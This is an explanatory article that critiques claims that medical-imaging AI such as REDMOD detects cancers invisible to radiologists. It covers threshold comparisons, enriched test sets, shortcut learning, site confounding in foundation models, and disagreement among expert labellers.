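A radiologist who lowered her threshold would normally do better than that, because she would add the scans she found most suspicious. A common model assumes that her suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread but a higher average among future patients. Under that model, her results imply that the two averages are 1.14 standard deviations apart. A specificity of 81.1% puts the threshold 0.88 standard deviations above the controls' average, so it is 0.26 below the patients' average. About 60% of the patients lie above the threshold.

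| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| REDMOD | 73.0% | 81.1% |
| Radiologists, as measured | 38.9% | 92.2% |
| Radiologists, adding scans at random | 46% | 81.1% |
| Radiologists, on the bell-curve model | 60% | 81.1% |

At equal specificity, REDMOD's lead would be between 13 and 27 percentage points instead of 34. The bell-curve model may overestimate the radiologists' sensitivity. If the remaining scans contain nothing that a person can perceive, lowering the radiologists' threshold would only add random flags, and 46% would be the better estimate. REDMOD probably distinguished future patients better than these two readers, but the evidence for "nearly twice the sensitivity" is weak, since the confidence interval for REDMOD's own sensitivity runs from 60.0% to 78.7%. Mukherjee and colleagues built REDMOD with an adjustable threshold, so it would be easy to make a fairer comparison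 by setting the threshold to flag 7.8% of the controls and counting the cancers it still catches.

The radiologists flagged 38.9% of future patients and 7.8% of controls. They would have flagged both groups equally often if the signal were always "outside the purview of human detectability", as Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, described it to Live Science. The researchers define a visually occult cancer as one with no discernible mass even when an expert looks again, but a scan can meet that definition and still show other signs that something is wrong. In many of these cases, then, a person who looked carefully could find some sign that the original report had not mentioned.

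REDMOD may still detect something imperceptible in the remaining cases. To find out, an evaluator would need to know how many of its 46 detections both radiologists missed, which the average sensitivities do not show. If each radiologist read all 63 cancer cases, together they correctly flagged cancer 49 times, in anywhere from about 25 to 49 different patients.

Two readers are also a small sample of experts. In the press release from BMJ Group, which publishes *Gut*, the researchers call REDMOD's performance "superior to expert radiologists". Both readers were board-certified specialists in abdominal imaging, but according to Hall they had three years of experience after residency. More experienced readers might have found more of the cancers, or found the same ones with fewer false alarms.

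### Enriched test sets

The paper's title refers to a "low-prevalence setting", but 63 of the 493 people in the test set, or 13%, were future cancer patients. Researchers call such a collection enriched, because it contains far more disease than doctors would meet in practice. At this prevalence, REDMOD's positive predictive value is about 36%, with 46 correct flags and roughly 81 false ones. If 1% of the people scanned had the disease, it would be about 4%. For 10,000 people, 100 of them with cancer, the measured sensitivities and specificities give these results:

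| | REDMOD | Average radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 73 | 39 |
| Cancers missed | 27 | 61 |
| People without cancer flagged | 1,871 | 772 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.8% | 4.8% |

REDMOD would flag 34 more cancers than the radiologist, but also 1,099 more people without cancer, or about 32 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. This might be worthwhile for a disease as deadly as pancreatic cancer if follow-up tests were quick and safe and early treatment worked. The study provides no evidence on either condition.

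The researchers set the threshold in a way that makes false alarms more likely. They chose the threshold that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index weights a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity equally. Among the 10,000 people in the table, one point of sensitivity is one more cancer found, while one point of specificity is 99 fewer false alarms. Maximising the index therefore means accepting up to 99 more false alarms for each additional cancer found, a choice that doctors and patients might not make.

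Goenka acknowledges much of this. He told GI & Hepatology News that the test set had a higher prevalence than a real high-risk group would, and that nobody had yet tested the model at the true prevalence. He proposes using it on people already at raised risk, such as those with newly diagnosed diabetes and a high ENDPAC score, rather than on everyone who has a CT scan. ENDPAC measures risk from age, weight change and blood sugar. The proposal fits current American policy. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, a commentary on another study, notes that the US Preventive Services Task Force advises against screening people without symptoms or known high-risk features.

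Goenka also argues that the AI and the radiologist complement each other, because the radiologist raises fewer false alarms. But adding REDMOD to the radiologist's reading would not remove the false alarms. If doctors followed up every flag from either, they would investigate at least 19% of the people without cancer, and up to 27% if the two rarely flagged the same person.

On false positives, Goenka replies that mammography and lung screening programmes accept similar trade-offs. He adds that those programmes have agreed steps for resolving a doubtful finding, but none exist yet for a pancreas flagged by AI. A radiologist who finds a spot on a mammogram can direct a needle to it, but REDMOD is meant for a pancreas with no visible tumour, and its flag does not show where to take a sample. Goenka suggests closer surveillance, molecular imaging, or an ultrasound probe passed down the throat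 to take tissue. A negative sample would not reassure the patient much, because the needle might have missed the place where the cancer was starting.

### Cases chosen by their later diagnosis

The REDMOD study included only cancers that doctors eventually diagnosed. This lets the researchers score the model without relying on a radiologist's reading, but it also makes overdiagnosis impossible to measure. People who had a harmless tumour that doctors never found are in the control group, even if the tumour was present at the time of the scan.

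Of the roughly 81 controls whom REDMOD flagged, some therefore had nothing wrong with the pancreas. Others may have had an early cancer that was diagnosed only after the three years of follow-up. Still others may have had an abnormality that a pathologist would call cancer or its immediate precursor, but that would never have harmed them. All of them count as false positives in the study. In a clinic, doctors would investigate these people, and anyone whose tissue samples showed such a harmless abnormality would count as a success of early detection.

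Overdiagnosis may be a concern even in pancreatic cancer, which kills most of its patients. The high death rate describes cancers that present methods find, mostly late. *Seeing the unseen* (Michl and Roth, 2026), a commentary published with the study, points out that most patients already have incurable disease at diagnosis and that doctors very rarely come across a pancreatic cancer before it causes symptoms. Michl and Roth regard earlier detection as the central unmet need. But the death rate is weak evidence about abnormalities that only an AI can detect in a normal-looking pancreas, some of which may never progress.

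The later diagnosis also does not prove that a cancer was present at the time of the scan. BMJ Group quotes the researchers as saying that REDMOD identifies "stage 0" cancer, but no pathologist examined these patients' tissue then, because the scans looked normal. A cancer was almost certainly present three months before diagnosis and probably present one year before, but at three years REDMOD may instead have detected a condition that makes cancer more likely. Although the researchers matched the groups by age, the patients later diagnosed with cancer were 69 on average and the controls 64, so a difference in ageing tissue could have contributed to the result. Testing whether the model had learned such a shortcut would require a different kind of experiment.

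The lead time of 475 days is the median interval between scan and diagnosis, and the researchers largely fixed it when they decided to collect scans from 3 to 36 months before diagnosis. If they had included scans from five years before, and REDMOD had flagged even some of them, the median would have been longer. Khan and colleagues give the same median for one of the earlier models, which worked differently. This suggests that the figure mainly reflects which scans were collected, not how far ahead a particular model can detect cancer.

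In practice, patients would gain less than 475 days. Doctors cannot remove a pancreas or start chemotherapy based on a positive score that is wrong 96 times in 100, so they would have to confirm the cancer first. Suppose REDMOD flags a man's scan 16 months before his cancer would have caused symptoms. His doctors find no tumour, so they scan him every six months and see one at the second repeat scan, 12 months after the flag. He is then diagnosed four months before he would have had symptoms.

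Mukherjee and colleagues argue that detection this early "would substantially augment the probability of cure". In the press release they cite modelling in which survival rates more than double if the share of cancers found while still localised rises from 10% to 50%. Their hope is reasonable, since only surgery can cure this cancer, and only before it has spread. But the modelling does not show that REDMOD would increase the chance of cure, because lead time alone would also raise survival rates, and the study did not establish whether the cancers were still curable when REDMOD flagged them. Some may already have spread, but too little to show on any scan.

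The Mayo Clinic is now moving to a prospective study, AI-PACED. According to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment*, the study enrols people with newly diagnosed diabetes and high risk scores, gives them repeated CT scans with AI analysis, and records detections, false positives and clinical outcomes. These results will give the AI's predictive value at a realistic prevalence. To learn whether the detections help patients, the researchers would also need a comparable group whose doctors do not receive the AI's results.

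### Breast cancer six years ahead

In a Swedish study in *Radiology*, Sarah Hickman, Fredrik Strand and colleagues used the same logic over a longer period, running three commercial AI systems on 88,963 mammograms taken from 31,394 women between 2008 and 2019. Europa Press' *Cáncer de mama* (2026) reports that 12,072 of the women, or 38.5%, were diagnosed with breast cancer during those years. The researchers set each system's specificity at 90% and measured the share of cancers it flagged on mammograms taken before diagnosis. The best results were 19.7% six years before diagnosis, 25.2% four years before and 39.3% two years before.

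Strand concluded that about 20% of breast cancers show signs visible to AI some six years before diagnosis. That estimate is too high, because at 90% specificity a system also flags 10% of women who do not get cancer. The system flagged 19.7% of future patients. If it flagged those without an early sign at the same 10% rate, only about 11% of future patients had a sign that it detected.

A likelihood ratio expresses how much information a flag carries. It is the share of people with the condition who are flagged, divided by the share of people without it who are flagged:

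likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The odds of disease after a positive result are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. Six years before diagnosis, the ratio is 0.197 ÷ 0.10, or about 2, so a positive result doubles a woman's odds. The figures in the last column below apply if 1 in 100 of the women tested will be diagnosed at the interval in question.

| Time before diagnosis | Future cancers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Flags that are correct |
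|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 19.7% | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| 4 years | 25.2% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 2 years | 39.3% | 3.9 | 3.8% |

In a group where 38.5% of the women will get cancer, as in the Swedish data, about 55% of the six-year flags would be correct. In the REDMOD study, the likelihood ratio was 3.9 for REDMOD and 5.0 for the two radiologists, so a flag from the radiologists was slightly better evidence of cancer, although they raised fewer flags.

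A doubling of the odds might still justify an earlier repeat mammogram for some women, the kind of closer surveillance the researchers suggest. But an odds ratio of 2 is closer to what doctors expect from a risk factor than from a test for cancer, and an AI could reach it without detecting any tumour. It could be picking up dense breast tissue, for example, which is visible on a mammogram and raises the risk of cancer for decades.

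Changes in the scores over time help to separate the two explanations. A stable risk factor should raise a woman's score by a similar amount every year, while a growing tumour should raise it more as diagnosis approaches. Strand said in AuntMinnie's *AI may provide early breast cancer alerts from mammograms* that average scores began to rise six to eight years before diagnosis and later rose more sharply. Constance Lehman and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different model in 817 women with breast cancer and 53,197 without. DI Europe's *AI Mammogram Risk Scores May Improve Long-Term Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* reports that the median score of the future patients rose from 2.1 five to six years before diagnosis to 6.6 at the last examination, while that of the women without cancer stayed between 1.8 and 2.2. The rise suggests that the AI was responding to developing cancers in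 the later years, but five to six years before diagnosis its scores did not distinguish the typical future patient from the other women.

REDMOD's sensitivity changes much less with time before diagnosis. The ASCO Post reports 75.0% at 3 to 12 months before diagnosis, 75.0% at 12 to 24 months, and 68.0% beyond that. The researchers present this as a strength, along with REDMOD giving the same answer on 90–92% of repeat scans taken months apart. Such steady results could come from a cancer that alters the whole gland early, or from a lasting trait of people who are prone to pancreatic cancer. The study could also have missed a real trend because it had few cases.

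Screening itself produced many of the diagnoses in the Swedish data, a further weakness that REDMOD's data do not share to the same degree. Most women in the study were attending a national programme that invites them for a mammogram every two years, so some of their cancers were probably overdiagnosed. An AI that flagged a harmless tumour six years before radiologists found it would be credited with early detection, even though it would have made the woman a cancer patient six years sooner. Slow-growing tumours are also the most likely to leave a trace on a mammogram six years early, so the cancers flagged first are probably less dangerous than average.

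### Fairer comparisons

PANORAMA, an international study of pancreatic cancer on CT scans, avoided several of REDMOD's problems. It compared an AI with 68 radiologists from 12 countries on scans from 391 patients, 144 of whom had cancer confirmed by a pathologist. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer* reports an area under the curve of 0.92 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologists as a group. This measure covers all thresholds, so the AI could not score higher just by flagging more scans. Medical Dialogues' *AI Detects Pancreatic Cancer More Accurately Than Radiologists, Finds Research* adds that the AI also raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists at the same sensitivity.

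This is good evidence that the AI read these scans better than the average participating radiologist, but not that its detection was superhuman, because some of the best readers may have equalled it. PANORAMA also tested a different claim from REDMOD's. It used routine scans from patients with confirmed cancer, including scans that radiologists had not called normal, so an AI could do well by missing fewer visible tumours.

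The reader study's test set was again enriched, with cancer in 37% of patients. Radiology Business' *AI spots more pancreatic cancer than radiologists* gives the AI's sensitivity as 85.7% and specificity as 83.5%. If 1% of the people scanned had cancer, only 5% of the AI's flags would be correct, slightly more than REDMOD's 4%. Enrichment may also affect the radiologists' results, because a radiologist who sees cancer in every third scan may become quicker to suspect it than one who sees it a few times a month.

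PANDA, an AI that looks for pancreatic tumours on CT scans taken without contrast dye, has the strongest specificity result. Khan and colleagues report that its developers trained it on 3,208 patients and tested it on 6,239 from ten centres. It outperformed the average radiologist by 34.1% in sensitivity and 6.3% in specificity. A difference in thresholds cannot explain a lead on both measures. However, the radiologists were doing a task they would usually avoid, because doctors normally look for pancreatic cancer on scans with contrast dye, which makes tumours easier to see.

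The developers then ran PANDA on the stored scans of 20,530 consecutive patients, without selecting for cancer, and its specificity was 99.9%. At that specificity, an AI would flag about 10 of the 9,900 people without cancer in the earlier example, compared with REDMOD's 1,871. Consecutive patients give a far better estimate of false alarms than an enriched collection does, but their estimate of missed cancers is less certain because doctors do not usually investigate a patient whose scan nobody has flagged.

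Khan and colleagues consider PANDA and PANORAMA among the best-validated AI systems for pancreatic imaging. They found no study showing that using any such system had led to diagnosis at an earlier stage, more operations or longer survival. Studies of stored scans cannot provide that evidence, because the AI produces its answer too late to affect the patient's treatment.

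## Experiments that test whether a hidden signal is real

An AI that separates future patients from controls on stored scans may be detecting the disease or some other difference between the groups, such as the age gap in the REDMOD study. To find out which, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the patients, the hospital or part of the image, and measure how much the AI's accuracy falls.

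### Signals that people could not see

Medical records list a patient's sex, like a later cancer diagnosis, whether or not a doctor can see any sign of it in an image. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained models on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Doctors had not thought that such photographs showed a patient's sex, but the models distinguished men from women with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 in two test sets, of 12,026 and 999 patients.

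Chance cannot explain a result this strong in so many people. Camera differences are also an unlikely explanation, since clinics photograph men and women with the same equipment. However, the test photographs came from the same two sources as the training photographs, so the study did not show that the models would work elsewhere. It also did not establish which feature the models used. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that influenced each prediction. Ophthalmologists who did not know what the model was predicting found that the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, less powerful models trained for this purpose, so they are only indirect evidence about the models that scored 0.97.

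A real signal can also be less informative than it seems. The retinal model predicted major cardiovascular events over the next five years with an area under the ROC curve of 0.70. Age alone gave 0.66, and the researchers could estimate a patient's age from the retina with an average error of 3.3 years. Much of the model's apparent ability to detect heart disease may therefore have come from detecting age.

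In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied a more surprising signal, patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they cannot tell from an X-ray. They trained models on each of three American collections of chest X-rays. The models identified Black patients with areas under the ROC curve of 0.98 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two collections.

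The models might have been recognising body build, or diseases that are more common in one group. To test this, the researchers tried to predict race from recorded facts without any image:

| Information used | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays | Above 0.95 |

This makes the ordinary explanations less likely but does not rule them out, because an X-ray shows a person's build and health in far more detail than a body mass index or a list of diagnoses.

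Gichoya and colleagues also altered the images. When they dimmed the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, the area under the curve was still about 0.95. A filter that kept only edges and fine texture hardly reduced accuracy, even when radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. A filter that kept only broad shapes reduced accuracy once the image was visibly blurred. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the study, reports an area of 0.90 or 0.91 whichever ninth of the image the researchers blacked out, and between 0.60 and 0.88 when they kept only one ninth, so a marker in one corner of the film cannot be the explanation. Models trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment also did well, which makes a difference between scanners an unlikely explanation.

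Some evidence counts against this. The area fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained a model on data with equal rates of disease across the groups. Gichoya and colleagues also cite Jabbour and colleagues, who reached only 0.66 on 1,296 X-rays from their own institution. In ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that predictions of age and sex worked at a new institution but predictions of race did not. The race predictions seemed to depend on confounders, here meaning traits that differ between racial groups and also affect the image. There is good evidence that chest X-rays contain information about recorded race, but Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the feature that carries it.

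### Signals that were shortcuts

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) mentions an AI that recognised sex from photographs of the outer eye partly by the use of mascara. Its predictions were correct but revealed nothing about eyes. Badgeley and colleagues trained their own model on 17,587 X-rays to detect hip fractures, which doctors often miss on X-rays. It achieved an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.78. Similar models could tell from the image which scanner had taken it (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). A model given only this kind of hospital information, without the X-ray, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

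To find out whether the image model depended on such information, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed the test patients. They paired the 207 X-rays with a fracture with a similar number without one, and in each successive test set they chose the patients without fractures to match the fracture patients more closely.

| Patients without a fracture | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
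| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last test, the model did no better than guessing. The researchers also used matching to test a hip fracture model built by Gale and colleagues, and that model's area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.99. This test was easier because they had fewer variables to match on, but it shows that a model can keep its accuracy when the patients are more alike.

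Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained AI systems on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system with 408 positive images, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. It did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on images from the original sources, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

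A fall in accuracy at a new hospital can have causes other than a shortcut, so DeGrave and colleagues also edited the images. X-rays carry a marker that shows left or right, and its style differed between the sources. When they pasted the marker from a positive image into a negative one, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the fall in accuracy, because only the marker had changed.

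Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a detector on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection made by computer scientists, but none in three collections made by medical professionals. This test can miss shortcuts that the networks were not built to detect.

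A team at the American hospital system Dartmouth Health trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, which an X-ray should not be able to show. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports areas under the curve of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Beer drinking and knees both differ between men and women, so the networks may have relied partly on signs of sex. The networks could also predict the year of the X-ray. When the researchers tried to remove the influence of hospital site and X-ray manufacturer, the networks found other patterns. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use such models to discover new patterns.

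### A set of tests

Each of these experiments, together with repeat scans and a lock on the model, excludes some explanations for a detector's accuracy and leaves others open:

| Test | What a good result rules out | What could still explain the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match patients and controls on possible confounders | The matched traits | Traits that nobody recorded |
| Use new hospitals and scanners | Peculiarities of the original hospitals | Shortcuts that exist in most hospitals |
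| Train the same kind of model on a nonsense outcome | Confounders that predict both outcomes | Confounders tied only to the disease |
| Mask the organ and score the rest of the image | Signals from outside the organ | Shortcuts inside the organ |
| Scan the same people again on other scanners | Random variation and scanner effects | Age and other lasting traits |
| Lock the model before testing it | Adjustments that fit the test cases | Shortcuts present in both training and test data |

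The choice of matching variables matters most in a matched test. If Badgeley and colleagues had matched only on age and sex, their model would have seemed sound. An evaluator testing a pancreatic cancer detector would want to match at least on age, diabetes, weight loss, scanner and the reason for the scan. If the cancer caused the weight loss, matching on weight loss could hide part of a real signal, so the evaluator should report results with and without that match.

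A nonsense outcome is a *negative control*, a test that should find nothing if the method is sound. If a network can predict beer drinking from a set of scans with an area under the curve of 0.73, an area of 0.75 for an invisible disease on the same scans is weak evidence that the network detects the disease. Randomly shuffling the disease labels is a less useful control that mainly catches mistakes in the analysis. Shuffling breaks the label's link to the scanner as well as its link to the disease, so accuracy will fall to chance even if the original model used a shortcut.

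Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) masked parts of chest X-rays and retinal photographs in *Mask of truth*. With a box covering the lungs, their models still detected fluid around the lungs with areas under the ROC curve of 0.85 to 0.93, and pneumonia with an area of at least 0.74. Some of the fluid may have been visible outside the box, but pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, which the box covered. A model that used only the patient's age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the masked images contained additional information. The retinal models for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, reached 0.78 when only the optic disc was visible and 0.58 or 0.44 when it was masked, as doctors would hope.

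Accuracy that persists after masking could also reflect a real signal outside the masked area. Sourget and colleagues cite work by Hemelings and colleagues, whose glaucoma models still performed well with the optic disc masked. Those models may have detected traces of glaucoma elsewhere in the retina or used a shortcut, and masking alone cannot distinguish the two. REDMOD measures only the pancreas, so an equivalent test would take the same measurements from another organ, such as the spleen, on the same scans. If the spleen measurements also separated future patients from controls, the cause could be age, the scanner or an effect of the cancer on the whole body.

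Heat maps are a weaker check than masking. Physics World describes networks trained to find abnormalities on 40,561 X-rays of the arm and hand. Of the heat maps a radiologist inspected, 89% centred on the printed labels. When the researchers covered the labels and trained a new network, 91% of its maps centred on anatomy. But a map centred on anatomy does not show that the network found a sign of disease there. The knee networks also produced heat maps for their predictions about refried beans, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) calls spurious.

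Repeat scans are most informative when they image the same person on different scanners. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) describes a study in which Navarro-González and colleagues scanned the same 20 people on eight scanners. Models trained with information about anatomy or age gave stable results across the scanners, but models trained on images without such labels did not.

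Locking a model means fixing its settings, its threshold and the way it prepares images before anyone sees the test results. Without a lock, developers can choose the version that happens to fit the test cases best. In a test set the size of REDMOD's, a useless model's area under the ROC curve varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. A team that tried 20 unrelated useless models and reported the best could expect an area of about 0.57. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) shows how easily this happens with real data, using 30 comparisons between trained brain-scan models and an untrained copy. With one random division of people into training and test groups, the trained models led by at least 0.05 in five comparisons. When the results were averaged over 50 divisions, they led by that much in only one comparison.

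A lock does not prevent all *data leakage*, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training. If one scan of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model may identify the patient instead of detecting the disease. Luu and Tuchinov therefore kept all scans of each person in the same set and looked for people who appeared in more than one dataset.

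### How a shortcut can pass outside validation

Suppose hospitals X-ray patients in bed when they are too ill to stand, and an AI meant to detect pneumonia has learned only to recognise X-rays taken in bed. Suppose also that 80% of patients with pneumonia are X-rayed in bed, compared with 20% of other patients.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New patients at the original hospital | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 80% |
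| A new hospital with the same habits | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 80% |
| A second X-ray in the same position | Same answer every time |
| Controls matched on position, so that 80% are also in bed | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 20% |

The AI passes the first three tests without detecting any pneumonia. In the matched test it flags 80% of both groups, so it does no better than guessing. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a model could use either as a shortcut without outside validation revealing it. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19, because some of the accuracy the models kept in Spain could also have come from shortcuts.

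Repeatability has the same limitation. A model that recognised only a patient's age or usual scanner would be as consistent on repeat scans as REDMOD was. Locking the bed-detecting AI would not change its results, because it does not need to be adjusted to the test cases. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), a study protocol for software that reads prostate biopsies, warns that a scanner bias shared by the training and validation data will make the results too optimistic.

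### Audits in 2025 and 2026

The hip, COVID-19 and knee studies tested fairly small models, each trained for one task. Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, a large model trained on a broad collection of images and reused for many tasks. Recent audits have found that information about the hospital remains in these models, even though larger collections might be expected to dilute any one hospital's peculiarities.

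*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that analyse tissue slides and found that all ten strongly encoded the medical centre that had prepared the slide. When a classifier built on these models got a cancer type wrong, it tended to confuse the slide with slides of other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from all but one of the models. It also describes a later audit by Kömen and colleagues, in which the robustness scores of 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. None was fully robust, and correcting for differences in staining and between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

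Rahbar's audit shows that a model does not need training to pick up which site a brain scan came from. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model trained on about 41,000 brain scans predicted the site with a score of 0.95, and an untrained copy with random settings scored 0.96. The raw image, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, scored 0.95 without any model. Age, sex and autism diagnosis were much harder to predict, with scores of about 0.4 at best. Almost any detector can therefore pick up site differences, and using a more advanced model does not remove them.

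*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that these audits do not prove that a detector built on such a model relies on information about the hospital. It adds that this information may be correlated with real differences in disease, so removing it can also remove something useful. Luu and Tuchinov found a different reason for failure at new sites. They tested eight ways of turning brain scans into numbers for a classifier, using 17 public datasets and the simple task of recognising the type of MRI scan. All eight did this well within a dataset, but most failed on a new one, because the numbers that distinguished the scan types differed between datasets. Four methods of removing the information that identified the dataset did not help. Two models trained on scans of many organs did work on new datasets, while two trained specifically on brains did no better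 than an untrained network. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital is therefore a reason to distrust a detector there, but it does not prove that the detector relied on a shortcut.

The audit closest to a superhuman detection claim examined AI systems that predict gene mutations and other molecular markers in tumours from ordinary tissue slides. Laboratories normally find these markers with molecular tests. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) found that such systems learn confounded signals. The Pathologist (2026) reports that the analysis covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Several models had high overall accuracy, but that accuracy often depended on related markers, the number of mutations in the tumour or the tumour's grade (how abnormal the cells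 look).

Pathologists already assess grade by eye. If a mutation is more common in high-grade tumours, an AI can appear to detect the mutation when it is only detecting the grade. The association may hold at every hospital, so a test at a new site might not reveal the error. A better test compares tumours of the same grade, with and without the mutation, because an AI that detects only grade would then do no better than chance. In a University of Warwick statement, the researchers say doctors should not treat these tools as replacements for molecular testing until evaluation standards improve.

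## What counts as the right answer when experts may be wrong

A laboratory can test a tumour's DNA to check an AI's prediction of a mutation, but no test settles whether a small growth would ever have harmed the patient. Adamson and Welch (2019) argued in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* that an AI inherits this difficulty from the people who label its training data.

Doctors want to know whether a tumour will spread, cause symptoms and kill if they leave it alone, but a pathologist sees how the cells look at one moment. The label "cancer" records that appearance, so a model trained on such labels learns what pathologists call cancer. Adamson and Welch, quoted in Healthcare IT News, expect these models to be more consistent than people but no better at telling which tumours will cause symptoms or death.

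Scoring a model against experts' labels can penalise a better model. Suppose pathologists label 100 tumours as cancer and 30 of them are harmless. A model that flags all 100 has a sensitivity of 100%. A model that recognised the 30 harmless tumours and flagged only the other 70 would have a sensitivity of 70%.

### How often pathologists disagree

Elmore, Longton and Carney (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, measured how much the label depends on who gives it. They and their colleagues had 115 American pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, one slide per case. Three specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every slide. The participants matched it in 75.3% of 6,900 readings, but the rate varied widely by diagnosis:

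| Specialists' diagnosis | Participants agreed | Chose something more serious | Chose something less serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

The overall figure probably exaggerates error in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult slides. Still, about three quarters of the participants who answered a later question said they often or always saw cases like these. Even the three specialists, working alone, gave the same diagnosis for only 180 of the 240 slides. On one slide, two of them missed a tiny area of invasion that the group confirmed when it met, so a majority vote would have produced the wrong label.

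Some of the disagreement arises because pathologists don't always agree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-read their own cases after six months. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, but only 53% of cases with atypia. An AI could remove this inconsistency by applying the same threshold every time, but that threshold could still be wrong.

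Disagreement also makes weak detectors look expert. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this with a biased coin. If three of five experts choose the majority label, another expert with the same training has about a 60% chance of choosing it too:

expected accuracy of a new expert = share of the labelling experts who chose the majority label

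On 100 such cases, the new expert has almost no chance of scoring 80%, while random guessing scores about 50%. The researchers checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. When all five agreed on whether the X-ray showed a medical device such as a tube, three other radiologists were right 98% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 model 72%. When the five split three to two, the other radiologists were right 67% of the time and Gemini 3 62%.

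Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement and relying on the cases where experts agree. This helps expose a poor model, but it cannot support a claim of superhuman detection. If an AI found something all five radiologists had missed, their agreement would count as the right answer and the AI would be marked wrong.

### What each standard gets wrong

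An evaluator who distrusts a single expert has several alternatives, and each brings its own error:

| Reference standard | What it establishes | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | What one person calls the finding | Slips and personal thresholds |
| Panel of experts | What several people settle on | Blind spots that the members share |
| Biopsy | How the sampled tissue looks | The needle can miss, pathologists disagree, and harmless cancers count as true |
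| Follow-up for a fixed time | Whether doctors diagnose the disease by then | Too short misses slow disease; too long includes disease that began later |
| Symptoms or death | Whether the disease did harm | Treatment may prevent the harm, and the answer takes years |

Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that researchers use panels because most conditions have no single error-free test. A panel averages out individual errors, but adding members does not help if none of them can see the sign of disease.

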